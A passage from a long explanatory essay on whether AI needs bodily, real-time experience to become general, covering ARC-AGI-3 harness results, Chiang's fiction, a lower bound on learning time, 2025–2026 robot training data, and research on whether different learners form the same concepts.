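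The two setups, which engineers call harnesses, differ in what the model retains. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of losing it. What the model retains affects its score more than its reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score in the Standard harness.

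OpenAI had already found a similar effect in July, when keeping this information raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The 62.7% is therefore the better figure for comparing different companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

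On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with the second harness and its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used this to plan. So a system without a body can explore an unfamiliar environment, learn how it works and reach a goal, often with less trial and error than people need, though this one had already learned from people's text and images. The Foundation warns that developers could improve a model's score by training it on many similar games, which would make the result less impressive.

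The games are also much simpler than most of the world. They follow fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing happens while the player is thinking, and one of the keys undoes the last move. ARC Prize itself says that GPT-6 Astra's score doesn't make it AGI.

### What depends on physical matter

Pushing the barometer's needle is informative because the person, not the weather, decides when it moves. The same test works with a simulated barometer, a line of code or a game on a screen. Wherever an agent's actions have reasonably consistent results, it can learn to distinguish causes from coincidences and to choose good experiments, and it can find out from the results when it was wrong. AlphaProof found out when it was wrong in mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra did all three in games.

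Digital environments can also have irreversible actions and events that continue while an agent plans, two features that people associate with the physical world. A dropped plate stays broken, and a ball keeps rolling while a robot spends 16 seconds planning its next move. ARC-AGI-3 has neither feature, but share trading has both. A trading agent can't take back a bad purchase, and prices change while it plans.

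Learning new facts about physical matter requires access to the matter itself. A simulation can include only the friction that its programmers knew how to describe or that follows from what they put in. If nobody has measured how a certain plastic behaves when it is wet and slightly worn, someone or something has to handle it to find out. But the system that learns from the result doesn't have to do the handling. V-JEPA 2 learned from existing recordings of robots, and a language model can read a laboratory's report.

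Learning to control a particular body is harder to delegate. Javed thinks that if he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, because their mouths aren't the same. A teacher can tell a child that the word sounds wrong, but the child has to find the right movements by trying. But engineers can build many robots of the same design and copy what one has learned to the rest. Their motors will still wear differently, so each robot will have to make some of its own corrections.

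## How far the pace of the physical world limits learning

A computer can simulate a year in an afternoon, but a real tree takes a year to add a ring. According to the pace claim, a human-like mind also takes years to form, because it has to learn from physical events that can't be sped up. Whether this is true depends on how much experience a mind needs, how many bodies can collect it at once, and how much of it has to happen in a fixed order.

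### Chiang's digital beings

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang states the claim boldly in his novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). Its character Ana Alvarado reflects that the common sense a person gets from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". Ana has spent years raising a "digient", a digital animal that lives in a virtual world and learns from experience. Her reflection follows an attempt to interest a maker of household robots in digients. The company's researchers hope to build a superhuman intellect without emotions or a body, and one of them objects that raising geniuses Ana's way would take generations.

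Ana is a fictional character, and the only evidence for her view is a series of events that Chiang made up. But he worked those events out carefully, and some of them count against her view.

New digients know almost nothing. They need a few months of their own time to learn to interpret what they see, move their limbs and predict how solid objects behave. The company runs them at high speed during this stage, so it takes about a week. It switches them to real time when they are ready for language and social life, because people have to teach them. Engineers can therefore speed up the digients' physical learning, but not the teaching that depends on human company. Owners can still fit more of that teaching into each day, because the digients' equivalent of sleep can run fast. Some owners in different time zones share a digient and keep it learning almost around the clock.

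Other people in the story try to develop digients without human company. Researchers copy digients that can read, put them on private islands with libraries of text and software, and run the islands at high speed in the hope that a civilisation will develop. With nobody to teach them, the digients gradually lose their skills and turn every object into a toy. When the researchers try again with incentives and hardships, a few populations avoid this decline, but none starts to develop technology. Later, another company breeds asocial, obsessive digients that can run fast and will happily study with tutoring software for weeks of subjective time. Some of them beat the other digients on maths tests after far less time with people. One popular kind solves logic puzzles for gamers and talks about nothing else.

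In the novella, a mind run faster learns physical skills and mathematics but does not become a rounded person. This fits the view that human-like minds form by living among people, who all think and act at the same speed, but it does not support the view that the physical world limits the pace of learning. A chatbot also has more human company available than Jax does, because it can talk to many people at once.

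### Incompressible and slow are different things

Computer scientists call a string of digits incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it. This property concerns the length of a description, and it neither implies Ana's conclusion about time nor follows from it.

Tossing a coin a million times, once a second, takes about eleven and a half days, and the record of heads and tails is almost certainly incompressible. But a thousand people tossing coins at the same rate would produce a record of the same length in about 17 minutes, and a computer can copy the original almost instantly.

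A computation can also be slow even when its instructions are short, because each step needs the result of the one before. One example is to square a number, divide by some fixed large number, keep the remainder, and repeat this trillions of times. Unless one knows the factors of the fixed number, there is no known shortcut, and extra computers barely help. The cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this kind in 1999 and expected it to take about 35 years. A programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He still had to do every step, but he did each one faster than Rivest had expected.

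A person's experience is probably quite compressible, because much of it, such as eating breakfast, is repetitive. Ana is right about time only if childhood resembles Rivest's puzzle, a long chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before and none can be sped up. Childhood may be like that, but calling experience "incompressible" doesn't show that it is.

Even if the first human-like machine needed twenty years to learn, the second would not, because it could be a copy of the first. A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, and copying the list takes the same time whether training took a day or two decades. Chiang accepts this. In his story, a trainer needs several years to raise a digient that will work as a personal assistant for anyone, and the company then sells hundreds of thousands of copies. Ana objects to mass production on moral grounds,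 because she thinks each copy would still have lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect for that reason.

If human-like general intelligence requires slow experience of the physical world, that delays the first machine to have it but doesn't stop large numbers from following soon afterwards. Unlike human children, the later machines don't each have to start learning from the beginning.

### A lower limit on elapsed time

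A simple inequality, devised here for illustration and not drawn from the literature, keeps the amount of experience separate from the order in which it has to happen:

elapsed time ≥ the larger of H / (N × k) and D × t

H is the hours of experience the mind needs, and N is the number of bodies that collect it. The experience runs at k times real time, where k is 1 for a physical robot and can be much higher in a simulation. D is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and t is the time each step takes.

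A person who is awake for 16 hours a day collects 116,800 hours of experience in twenty years (20 × 365 × 16). A thousand robots that never sleep and pool what they learn would collect the same amount in 116.8 hours, or about five days. In a simulation that runs a hundred times faster than real time, they would need about 70 minutes.

Now suppose that the mind must also go through twenty yearly cycles, each depending on the last. For example, a fruit grower might decide how to prune a tree each winter based on the previous harvest. D is 20 and t is one year, so the cycles take twenty years. A thousand orchards would let her compare many pruning methods, but she would still have to wait just as long for the twentieth harvest.

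The question is how much of a child's learning must go at the pace of the physical world. Many slow processes are quick to learn about. For example, a visitor to a forest can see trees of every age in one afternoon and work out how they grow. Other learning takes many steps, but each step is short. If growing up consisted of 10,000 one-hour lessons that had to come in order, a learner that never rested could finish in about 14 months.

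Some experiences do seem to take years and can't be sped up. Nobody can find out in a week what it is like to keep a promise for a decade or watch a friend grow old. If a mind must live through such things to count as human-like, it will need decades, however many bodies it has. But that is a demanding definition of human-like, and it is hard to see why general intelligence would require these experiences.

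The inequality gives only a lower limit, and it treats H as fixed, which overstates the benefit of large fleets. A thousand robots in a thousand identical kitchens would learn little more than one robot in one kitchen. A learner gains as much from pooled hours as from the same number of hours in a single life only if the pooled hours are varied and the learner can combine them.

### Whether the world's feedback is the bottleneck

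François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" that a machine able to improve itself would not quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He wrote that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and asked whether a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. He also thought that most of our ability to solve problems is in our tools, books and institutions, so a better brain wouldn't achieve much by itself. He added that science has needed exponentially growing effort to make roughly steady progress.

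Chollet's argument about culture is weaker now that language models can learn from a large share of the world's books without an upbringing. The knowledge people store outside their brains helps machines as well as people. His argument about science is harder to answer. If an experiment takes a year, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still waits a year for the result.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that the external world limits how fast developers can turn AI methods into useful applications. (This is not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma about grounding.) Self-driving cars are one of their main examples. A chess program can lose a million games against itself without hurting anyone, but a car can't learn that way on real streets. Developers have to start cautiously, collect data and make the car safer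 before they let it drive in more places. How long each step takes depends as much on caution, regulation and public trust as on physics. The argument is strongest for tasks where mistakes are dangerous or results come slowly, such as driving and medicine. It is less relevant to how a mind gets its common sense, because a baby's mistakes mostly do little harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the opposite side in his 2008 story "That Alien Message". A civilisation of unusually intelligent people discovers that it lives in a computer simulation run by slower-thinking beings. They receive very little information from outside but have a great deal of time to think about it, and they work out how the outer world operates. Yudkowsky claims that an ideally efficient reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third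 frame.

In terms of the inequality, Yudkowsky argues that H could be tiny, while Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that D × t is large, so both sides could be right. Yudkowsky's story shows well that people extract far less than all the information in what they see, and that twenty years is therefore not a logical minimum. But three frames of a falling apple fit a huge number of possible laws, and someone could list the correct one without knowing it was correct. Thinking can't replace the data needed to tell these laws apart, just as it couldn't tell someone who only watched the barometer whether low needles cause storms. The story is also limited as evidence because Yudkowsky, like Chiang, chose how his own story would end.

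### How robots get experience

Robots now provide some evidence about how large H is. To train one, engineers usually need recordings of tasks being performed. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a typical training example pairs camera images and the robot's joint positions with the movement that came next. The model predicts that movement, and the training program adjusts the model based on the size of its error. Language models could learn from existing text, but there is no comparable stock of robot recordings.

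The traditional way to make such recordings is teleoperation, in which a person works controls that move the robot through a task such as folding a shirt. The recordings suit the robot because they come from its own joints, but each one needs both a robot and a person. Interviewed in *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg pointed out that eight hours of this work yield only eight hours of data. Potter understands that only a fraction of the data is useful. The person also often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy.

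Wearable devices can record manual work without a robot. The company Generalist gives people what *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands", a pair of pincers that record images and small movements as the wearer works. Ordinary video is cheaper still, and YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to Goldberg (2025) in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. However, the exact three-dimensional movement of fingers is hard to recover from a flat picture, and video doesn't record touch, which Brooks considers essential for dexterity.

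Of these methods, only simulation can run the events themselves faster than real time. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Goldberg attributes it to details of contact that engineers can't easily measure and so can't model accurately. When a gripper picks something up, the outcome depends on exactly where the surfaces touch, how slightly they bend, and how friction changes with roughness too fine to see. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A program may therefore practise for a thousand simulated years without encountering the slips that happen in reality.

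How much this limits k depends on the task. An engineer can simulate walking at almost any speed and still get a robot that walks, but fast simulated hours of manipulation may teach a robot very little. *DreamDojo* (2026) instead uses a neural network that learns to predict the results of actions from 44,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Nobody has to write down the laws of friction for such a simulator, but it can learn about friction only from effects visible on camera.

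The remaining source is robots that already have jobs. Goldberg favours this one. A company combines machine learning with conventional engineering to make a robot good enough for customers to buy, and the robot then collects data while it works. Waymo does this with its driverless taxis. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does it with machines that sort packages, and in four years they recorded 22 years of data. (An MIT announcement of one of his talks gives the total as 200,000 hours, which comes to the same thing.)

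### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

In August 2025, Goldberg published an estimate of how far robots were behind in training data. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large model that handles both. The largest reported set of robot recordings contained about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

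The interview in The Robot Report describes the same figure as reading time for the text without the images. That order of magnitude is plausible. A large model might train on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read them.

The number measures total experience, not elapsed time. A hundred thousand robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in one year. The obstacle would be the cost of the robots, not the speed of physical events. Goldberg recognizes this and proposes to pay for the fleet by putting useful robots to work.

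A deeper problem with the comparison is that nobody knows how many hours of reading are worth an hour of folding towels. Goldberg told his interviewer that robots would probably need much more data than language models because their task is more complicated. They might also need less, since people learn to handle things in a few years. Goldberg was describing the gap between robots and language models. Measured only in hours, the gap between robots and children was already much smaller in 2025.

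### The company results of 2026

Robot companies greatly increased the number of hours within about a year of Goldberg's estimate. Nearly all the figures come from these companies, which sell robots or the models that control them.

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a collection of 270,000 hours of recorded experience, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the collection gains as many hours every twelve weeks as a twenty-year-old has spent awake. Generalist also reported that its computers could process 6.85 years of recorded experience per day of training, about 2,500 times faster than real time. At that speed, they could process a twenty-year-old's waking hours in less than two days. Recording happens in real time, but a learner can go through the recordings afterwards as fast as its hardware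 allows.

The next model, GEN-1, was released in April 2026 and trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. Engineers then gave it about one hour of robot data for each task. According to Generalist, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without prior general training. These figures match the averages for the three tasks the company reports separately: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%.

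Generalist's August 2026 model, GEN-1.5, learned faster. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time on ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and with no change to its parameters. When engineers instead updated the model ten times on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, success rose to 83%. These updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The tasks were short and simple, and the company calls the success rates modest.

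GEN-1.5 also performed a task with a real robot after engineers gave it a demonstration recorded in a simulator, although its general training had included no simulated data. The simulation had to show only what to do, because the model had already learned from recordings of real objects how they behave when gripped. If this works for more tasks, simulators will be useful for giving instructions despite the sim-to-real gap, even if they are too inaccurate to teach physics.

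In the same month, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which had trained on more than a million hours of first-person video that people recorded. This stage of training included no robots. DYNA-2 then needed a few hours of more training for a new job, and in one case 13 minutes of data were enough for a pair of robot hands to twist off a bottle cap. Goldberg had written a year earlier that errors in tracking hands made such video unreliable for robots. These results suggest that he was too pessimistic, although they come from a press release, and independent tests would be better evidence.

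Dyna Robotics says that performance improves smoothly with more video and shows no plateau. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports combined scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks after the company's model was trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours, respectively. Each tenfold increase in video raised the score by 8 to 17 percentage points. If the average gain continued, the ten million hours the company is aiming for would bring the score to about 64%. Performance on individual tasks can improve more suddenly, though. The model never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of training video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

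### Learning across different bodies

Robots' hours of experience can be added together only if one robot can use what another has learned. Physical Intelligence, another robot company, tested this by training a model called π0.7 on data from many kinds of robot. Most developers keep only good demonstrations, but Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, also used clumsy ones, failures and attempts that robots had made by themselves. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that after training they could ask the model to work fast, well and without mistakes.

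The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that adding more lower-quality data made the model worse without the labels and better with them. More hours of data therefore don't always help, and a robot's failures are useful mainly if they are labeled as failures.

π0.7 folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot for which nobody had collected any folding data, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Experienced operators did about as well by remote control when they first tried the task on that robot. This is good evidence that bodies of different designs can share experience, at least when all of them have arms and grippers.

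Researchers disagree more about whether π0.7 can do tasks that are new to every robot in its data. Physical Intelligence's main example was putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model failed on its own but succeeded when a person told it what to do at each step. In the model's data, the company found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. But one of the public recordings shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which The Decoder considers very close to the supposedly new task. Physical Intelligence says the recordings are quite different from the task. It concedes that with so much data it can hardly be certain which tasks are new, and argues that generalising means recombining familiar pieces.

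That answer is fair, since people also cook new dishes with movements they already know, but it leaves open how much the pieces can differ from the task. A child who has put toys in a drawer can put a sweet potato in one without step-by-step coaching.

### Whose hours these are

Most of the new hours come from people rather than robots. The table compares the totals with the 116,800 hours a twenty-year-old has been awake.

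| Data | Hours | Multiple of 116,800 | Who was acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 8,800 | 0.08 | Robots under human control |
| DreamDojo | 44,000 | 0.4 | People, on video |
| Ambi's package sorters | 200,000 | 1.7 | Robots at work |
| GEN-1, general training | over 500,000 | over 4 | People wearing devices |
| DYNA-2, general training | over 1,000,000 | over 8 | People, on video |

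π0.7 is a mixture. Its data include demonstrations by remote control, robots' own attempts, videos of people and material from the internet. V-JEPA 2 belongs with the models that learned mostly from watching.

Generalist believes that a machine must experience the physical world to make sense of everything on Wikipedia. But GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of people's experience and about an hour of the robot's own per task. The company's results are therefore better evidence that a robot can learn from people's physical experience than that it needs its own. They also show that the right equipment can record some of what people can't put into words, such as how to move a hand around a box.

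### More hours than a childhood

A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has lived through about 22,000 waking hours. GEN-1 had more than twenty times as many hours, and DYNA-2 had more than forty times as many. Neither is as competent as a five-year-old, though they are better in some ways, since no small child would fold 200 boxes in a row without a mistake. A child can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, find a cup, fill it, spill some, wipe it up and explain what happened. The systems with the most hours still need extra training or a demonstration for most jobs, and their best results are on short or repetitive ones. So something besides the number of hours must matter, and there are three obvious candidates.

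One possible explanation is a lack of variety. Ambi's machines have more hours of their own experience than a twenty-year-old, but they have learned only to handle packages. This is the clearest evidence that time spent acting doesn't produce general competence by itself. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the amount. But lack of variety is a weaker explanation for Generalist's own models, which learned from recordings made in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, more places than any child has been. The recordings are less varied in the activities they cover, because they show hands at work, while a child also climbs, falls, eats, argues and asks questions.

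Another candidate is the chance to act for oneself. A person wearing data hands chose every movement in GEN-1's general training, so the model could never try something just to see what would happen, as a child can by putting a cup in the bath to see whether it floats. Ambi's sorters do act for themselves, and if that were all that was missing, they would be doing better than they are. But they handle only packages, and a robot with one job has few opportunities to experiment. The results of 2026 don't separate the effect of choosing one's own actions from the effect of doing many different things. A fair test would give two copies of the same model the same number of hours of equally varied experience, and let only one of them decide what to try.

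The last candidate is learning efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each hour. Children are far ahead of machines here. However, low efficiency partly restates the problem, because uniform or passive experience would also make each hour less useful. The comparison is also slightly unfair to machines, since evolution has already shaped a child's brain before birth. Results from GEN-1.5 suggest that efficiency isn't fixed. After a very large amount of general training, it learned simple tasks from a few seconds of demonstration, much as an adult can copy a new way of opening a jar after seeing it once.

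Whichever of these matters most, none of them requires a learner to wait twenty years. More bodies in more places can provide variety, and many robots can experiment at the same time. Efficiency depends on the learning method, and a better method could get more out of existing recordings. The evidence from robotics therefore supports a weaker version of the pace claim, that physical experience is expensive to collect and some of it can't be hurried. The inequality still sets a minimum learning time wherever a learner must see the result of one slow event before choosing what to try next, as the fruit grower must.

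## Whether minds that learn in the same world form the same concepts

According to the convergence claim, a robot fleet that collected plenty of varied experience would sort the world into concepts that people recognise. The claim also covers motives and values, but the argument about concepts is simpler. The world has stable structure, such as solid objects that keep their shape and causes that reliably have the same effects. Efficient learners find this structure because the world is much harder to predict without it. So learners that differ in other ways should arrive at similar concepts.

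The last step is the weakest, because the world may have more structure than any learner needs, and two learners could each find a different part of it. For example, a botanist and a carpenter both classify trees well but in different ways.

### Natural abstractions

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a reason why learners would find the same structure. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and it takes six numbers to describe the position and velocity of each. Collisions quickly scramble these details, and predicting how hard the air pushes on its container takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume. Wentworth expects most physical systems to have short summaries of this kind. He thinks everyday human concepts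 are largely such summaries, and that a wide range of other minds would settle on roughly the same ones.

In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result that addresses part of this question. It concerns two learners that make the same predictions but may explain them by different hidden variables. Suppose both watch 1,000 tosses of a bent coin, and one explains the results by the coin's bias. The bias meets two conditions. Once you know it, the first 500 tosses don't help you predict the last 500, and you can estimate it well from either half alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that if the other learner's variables fully account for the connection between the two halves, those variables determine the bias, at least approximately.

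The proof doesn't show how many human concepts meet these conditions, and "friend" is a harder case than a bent coin. The proof also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the same observations, but learners with different senses may not observe the same things.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network can infer the things outside from either.

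"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to form similar representations. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one well, so networks trained on many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, so a larger network doesn't usually use its extra capacity to form an unusual one.

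Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Their learners place two observations close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity of *a* and *b* = log( P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) )

For example, if bread and butter each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, the ratio is 5, and the learner places them close to each other. Suppose that every event produces one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Pictures and sentences then have the same frequencies, so both learners learn the same map.

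Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one, and two learners can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

Researchers can compare an image model with a language model by checking which items are close together in each, since the numbers inside the two models aren't directly comparable. Suppose we give four photographs to the image model and their captions to the language model. For each photograph, we find the nearest of the other three in the image model, then do the same for its caption in the language model.

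| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Tennis ball | Banana | no |
| Banana | Apple | Apple | yes |
| Tennis ball | Apple | Racket | no |
| Racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | yes |

Two of the four neighbours match, so the score is 0.5. Guessing would score one third on average. With more items, one can compare the *k* nearest neighbours of each:

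score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the image model and the caption's ten nearest in the language model, then measured the share that matched. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. They left open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a poor match.

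*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more pictures. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a car because there is only one other vehicle. In a collection of millions, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

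Some of this fall is expected, since matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test. But image models still matched each other well on the larger collections, and so did language models, so learning from pictures does differ from learning from text. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the items inside them differently. More detailed captions improved the match between the two kinds, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

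Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, and not just the neighbours, can overstate how similar two networks are. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, which should have removed the similarity, but networks that use more numbers per item still scored as similar. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance because they have more pairs. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours.

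Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that their correction for the choice of layers can itself remove evidence of wider convergence. As of October 2026, researchers have not settled whether the whole arrangement converges.

### The world, or people's record of it

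Even if models match closely, that could be because they all learned from things people made. Photographers mostly photograph things that interest people, and a language model learns the distinctions in people's vocabulary. Lupyan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which adding language to a network's training greatly improved the match between its visual representations and people's.

The largest comparison of image models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to both explanations. The researchers gave 162 models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They reduced each model's arrangement of the photographs to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Human raters then interpreted a sample of these dimensions by looking at the photographs that scored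 highest on each. Among the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped things by a concept such as animals or food, sometimes together with their appearance, while 78% of the least shared dimensions made no sense to the raters.

Models with more of the shared dimensions were also better at predicting which objects people find similar and how cells in a macaque's visual cortex respond. Macaques don't use human language, so the second result suggests that some of the shared structure doesn't come from language. But people had taken and selected the photographs, so that structure could still reflect human interests.

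*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random settings, which had learned nothing, looked more alike than trained ones. The similarity between trained language models therefore also comes partly from their common design. This objection doesn't apply to the image models, because Mahner and colleagues found almost no shared dimensions in untrained networks.

None of these models has a body, so having one can't explain their convergence. The convergence supports the idea that learners with access to the same world, or to the same record of it, form some of the same concepts. If a robot also came to group animals together, we would learn little about what its body contributed. Evidence for the embodied version of the claim would have to show that acting brings a learner's concepts closer to ours than watching does.

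### Models trained on actions

Few studies test this, and the most relevant one found no overall advantage for action training. In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of 32 people playing simple video games. They gave the same game images to a model trained on pictures and text and to a similar model trained further on operating software and playing games. They then tested how well each model's internal numbers predicted the players' brain activity. The average correlations across the cortex were 0.047 and 0.045, which was not a statistically significant difference.

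Action training did change how the models organised information. Oota and colleagues asked each model either to choose a move or to analyse the scene first. In the action-trained model, 25.6% of the explained brain activity was explained only when the model chose a move, and none was explained only when it analysed the scene. In the other model, the figures were 12.4% and 9.5%. A program that had learned the games by playing them predicted brain activity much worse, with a correlation of 0.005. But the test used only a record of the program's moves, not its internal states, so this isn't good evidence against learning by acting.

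Other studies compare models with each other rather than with people. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" on a small grid. Only learning to act shaped the agent's internal representations of the instructions, yet these resembled the representations in three language models almost as closely as the language models' representations resembled each other. However, the 108 instructions combined just six phrases, three kinds of object and six colours. People had already divided the agent's world into keys, balls and boxes, and the agent learned by imitating a program rather than by exploring.

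Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that predict the results of actions in five simulated environments. The models all used the same kind of predictor but different vision networks. Those whose vision networks were transformers, the design also used in language models, generally developed more similar representations as they learned, but one with an older type of vision network did not. Its worse planning on most tasks might explain the difference, but in a simple maze it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models, and still represented the maze differently. Two learners can apparently do equally well in the same world while representing it differently.

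In robotics, "trained on actions" often means trained on recordings of actions. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) compares a remotely controlled robot to the kitten in the gondola, except that the robot's data can also include the commands sent to its motors. None of these studies compares people with both a learner that has a physical body and chooses its actions and a matched learner that only watches.

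### Crows, apes and octopuses

Animals provide evidence about minds that learned by acting. Pothos and Widdows cite research suggesting that corvids, which include crows and ravens, solve problems about as well as chimpanzees. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects, and chimpanzees shape tools to collect ants and termites. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor roughly 320 million years ago, and their brains are organised differently. Most of an ape's cortex has six layers of cells, while much of the corresponding part of a crow's brain has cells grouped in clusters.

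Crows and monkeys also seem to represent quantity in similar ways. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder recorded from nerve cells in crows that had learned to match pictures by the number of dots. Some cells responded most strongly to one number, such as three, and less to numbers further from it. Nieder had earlier found cells like this in monkeys, and in 2019 he and his colleagues found similar units in a neural network trained only to classify photographs. This is good evidence that very different learners come to represent approximate quantity. The network had no body, so again a body isn't necessary for this.

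Similar behaviour doesn't prove that two animals have the same concepts, since a crow and a chimpanzee could choose a good tool for different reasons. Crows and chimpanzees also have a lot in common, including a backbone, good eyes and a social life.

The octopus is a more demanding test. Its last common ancestor with us probably lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. An octopus has about 500 million nerve cells, most of them in its arms, and it can taste what its suckers touch. Even so, it has an eye with a lens much like ours, can learn to navigate a maze and can tell shapes apart by sight.

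An octopus's sense of touch gives it different information from ours. In the mid-twentieth century, Martin Wells found that blinded octopuses could learn to tell a rough cylinder from a smooth one by feel, but not cylinders that differed only in weight or in the direction of their grooves. Wells thought the brain received too little information about the position of the soft, flexible arms. A 2020 study weakened this explanation by showing that octopuses can learn to steer an arm through a simple maze by feel alone. Still, octopuses seem to have great difficulty learning a difference in weight that a child notices immediately.

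### Different bodies, different worlds

In a 1934 book with Georg Kriszat, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each animal lives in its own *Umwelt*, the part of the world that it can sense and act on. His most famous example is the tick, which waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a spot with little hair and starts to suck blood. Almost nothing else about the mammal matters to it. He also described an oak tree that is timber to a forester, a home to a fox among its roots, and a perch to an owl.

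The tick is a weak objection to the convergence claim because it does so few things. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in systems that have to do many tasks, and allow that a specialised system can manage with shortcuts. The oak is a better example, since foxes and people do many things. But although a fox, an owl and a forester use the tree differently, they must all avoid running into the trunk, so each probably has to treat it as a solid object that stays where it is.

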